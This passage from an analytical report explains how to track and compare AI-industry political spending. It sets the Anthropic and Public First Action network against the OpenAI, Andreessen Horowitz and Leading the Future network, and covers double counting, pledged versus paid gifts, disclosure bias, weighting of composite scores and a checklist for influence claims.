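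Transfers from nonprofits are harder to subtract, because nonprofits don't report their donors to the FEC. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) reports that the nonprofit Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom Leading the Future attacked. A tracker that added the nonprofit's receipts to the PAC's would count the $3 million twice. Earle also calls the nonprofit a super PAC, which makes it look as if Anthropic's $40 million went straight into election spending.

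### Dates, conditions and blanks

The super PAC Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Stan reports that the second half never arrived, and that Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the couple had no plans to give more. The Revolving Door Project's profile still lists Brockman as giving at least $50 million to the super PAC. A tracker that dated each gift and labelled it as pledged or paid would show $25 million paid.

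The missing gift may also help explain why Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million instead of the $73 million its published totals imply. It reportedly raised $125 million, but the large gifts in federal filings total only $75 million, with $50 million from the investors and $25 million from the Brockmans. Subtracting the $52 million it paid out leaves $23 million, close to its final balance. The other $50 million was probably unpaid pledges, money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, or both.

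Anthropic's gifts show why trackers also need to record conditions. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), treated the first gift as campaign money, as did much of the press. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that the company had barred that use. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the condition before Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer, which had made the same mistake, thinks the ambiguity probably helped Public First look like a credible counterweight. Anthropic (2026) stated the condition when it announced a second $20 million gift in July.

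The condition limits what the money can buy, but it may still allow adverts that praise a politician. Transformer describes a Public First Action advert that praised a New Jersey congressman and told voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". An advert like that doesn't tell anyone how to vote, so the nonprofit may be able to count it as education.

Missing information should be entered as "unknown" rather than zero, because a zero would imply that somebody had checked. For example, OpenAI's statement covers super PACs, candidates and campaigns but doesn't mention gifts to nonprofits, so the entry for those gifts should be "unknown".

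### Two networks, record by record

The table below applies these rules to Anthropic and Public First on one side and OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future on the other. The lobbying figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Each row adds one record to those above it.

| Record added | Anthropic and Public First | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future | Ahead so far |
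|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | Anthropic $3.5 million | OpenAI $2.2 million, Andreessen Horowitz unknown | Anthropic's side, provisionally |
| Personal gifts to the networks' super PACs | $3.4 million from Anthropic staff | $75 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | OpenAI's side, $77 million to $7 million |
| Company gifts that the donor announced | $40 million from Anthropic | None announced | OpenAI's side, $77 million to $47 million |
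| Nonprofit money from unnamed donors | $24.3 million passed to super PACs | About $50 million held by Build American AI | OpenAI's side, $127 million to $71 million |

Even the first row is uncertain. If Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $1.3 million on lobbying in those six months, its side leads from the start.

The totals also don't show how differently the two sides are funded. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about 20 to 1 in company money ($43.5 million to $2.2 million), but the other side leads by about 22 to 1 in personal gifts to super PACs. Two accurate headlines based on these records, one about "corporate money" and one about "billionaire money", could therefore name opposite leaders.

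The last row is the least reliable because some of Build American AI's money may have come from Leading the Future and so already be counted in the table, though probably not enough to change the order. The rows also cover different periods, because the investors and the Brockmans began giving in 2025. I left out the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc., which isn't an AI group.

 A study of access to the president would need to include it.

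### What a map can't draw

The table depends heavily on who chose to disclose. Anthropic's $40 million appears only because the company announced it. Without the announcement, the table would show $7 million for its side and $77 million for the other after three records, even though the actual amounts would be the same. A map that sizes each organisation by its visible links therefore makes open organisations look more powerful than secretive ones.

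Other channels vary just as much in how quickly they become public. Lobbying filings appear every quarter, some foundation grants appear only in late tax returns, and a founder's private call to a cabinet secretary may never be disclosed.

Personal roles are also hard to map. White reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, is one of the people behind Leading the Future. OpenAI says it neither directs the group nor has visibility into its operations. A careful map would mark Lehane's link to the super PAC as reported and would not show a payment from OpenAI.

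### Scoring positions as well as money

Money totals also don't show what the spender wants. InfluenceMap, a London think tank, addresses this for climate policy. Its analysts collect companies' consultation responses, executives' statements and similar evidence, and grade each item on a five-point scale from strong support for climate policy to strong opposition. They combine the weighted grades into a score from 0 to 100, so two oil companies with equal budgets can get very different scores. They also score the trade associations a company belongs to and report separately how actively the company lobbies.

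InfluenceMap needs a benchmark for good policy, which it takes from climate science and governments' own proposals. AI policy has no benchmark that the two networks would both accept. The closest AI equivalent to InfluenceMap is *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a prototype map meant to show where labs, legislators, unions and funders stand on particular questions. Its creators also hope to build a new alliance on AI governance, so the map is partly an organising tool.

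Transformer's tracker divides committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The networks disagree most clearly over whether federal law should override state AI laws, so recording each group's position on that question, with a source and a date, would be more informative than these broad labels.

Even a perfect record of positions and money would not measure influence. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Veeraraghavan and Dinesh, tracks lobbying meetings and spending and reports evidence of strong industry influence. In this report's terms, meetings are evidence of access and spending is evidence of activity.

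### How weights reverse a score

Some trackers and rankings reduce several records to one number. The first three records in the two-network table show how fragile such a number is. For each record, give the larger side 100 points and the other side its proportion of that:

- lobbying: 100 for Anthropic's side, 63 for OpenAI's
- personal gifts to super PACs: 4 and 100
- announced company gifts: 100 and 0

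The composite is a weighted average of the three.

| Weights | Anthropic's side | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 68 | 54 |
| 60 percent on super PAC gifts, 20 percent on each of the others | 43 | 73 |
| Half lobbying, half super PAC gifts, company gifts left out | 52 | 81 |

If the other two records split the remaining weight equally, the leader changes once super PAC gifts get more than about 42 percent of the total weight. There is no evidence on whether the right weight is 30 percent or 60 percent, because nobody knows how much lobbying has the same effect as a dollar of election spending.

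The last row keeps the two remaining weights equal and changes only how the blank is treated. Anthropic's side ranks ahead if OpenAI's side is scored as zero on company gifts, and behind if that record is left out as unknown. Anyone who publishes a composite should also publish the separate scores and show how much the ranking changes under other weights.

### A checklist for claims of influence

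A combined tracker can be checked against Campaign Legal Center's claim that, for the 2026 midterms, AI companies and individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups "in an open effort to elect candidates". The largest known gifts to the two networks total $115 million. Meta probably accounts for much of the rest, since *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists one dormant Meta committee with $45 million.

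| Question | Answer for the $180 million claim |
|---|---|
| Whose money is it? | Companies' and individuals' money, added together |
| Did the donors pay it, and did anyone spend it? | It counts gifts, and some of the money never reached a race |
| Could the money be used as described? | Not Anthropic's $40 million, if Public First Action kept to the condition |
| Does each dollar count once? | Probably, if it counts only the original donors' gifts |
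| Did the donors want the same thing? | No, the two networks fought each other over Bores |
| What is missing? | Gifts from donors whom nobody has named |
| Is it evidence of activity, access, attainment or influence? | Activity |
| What would have happened without the money? | A total can't answer this |
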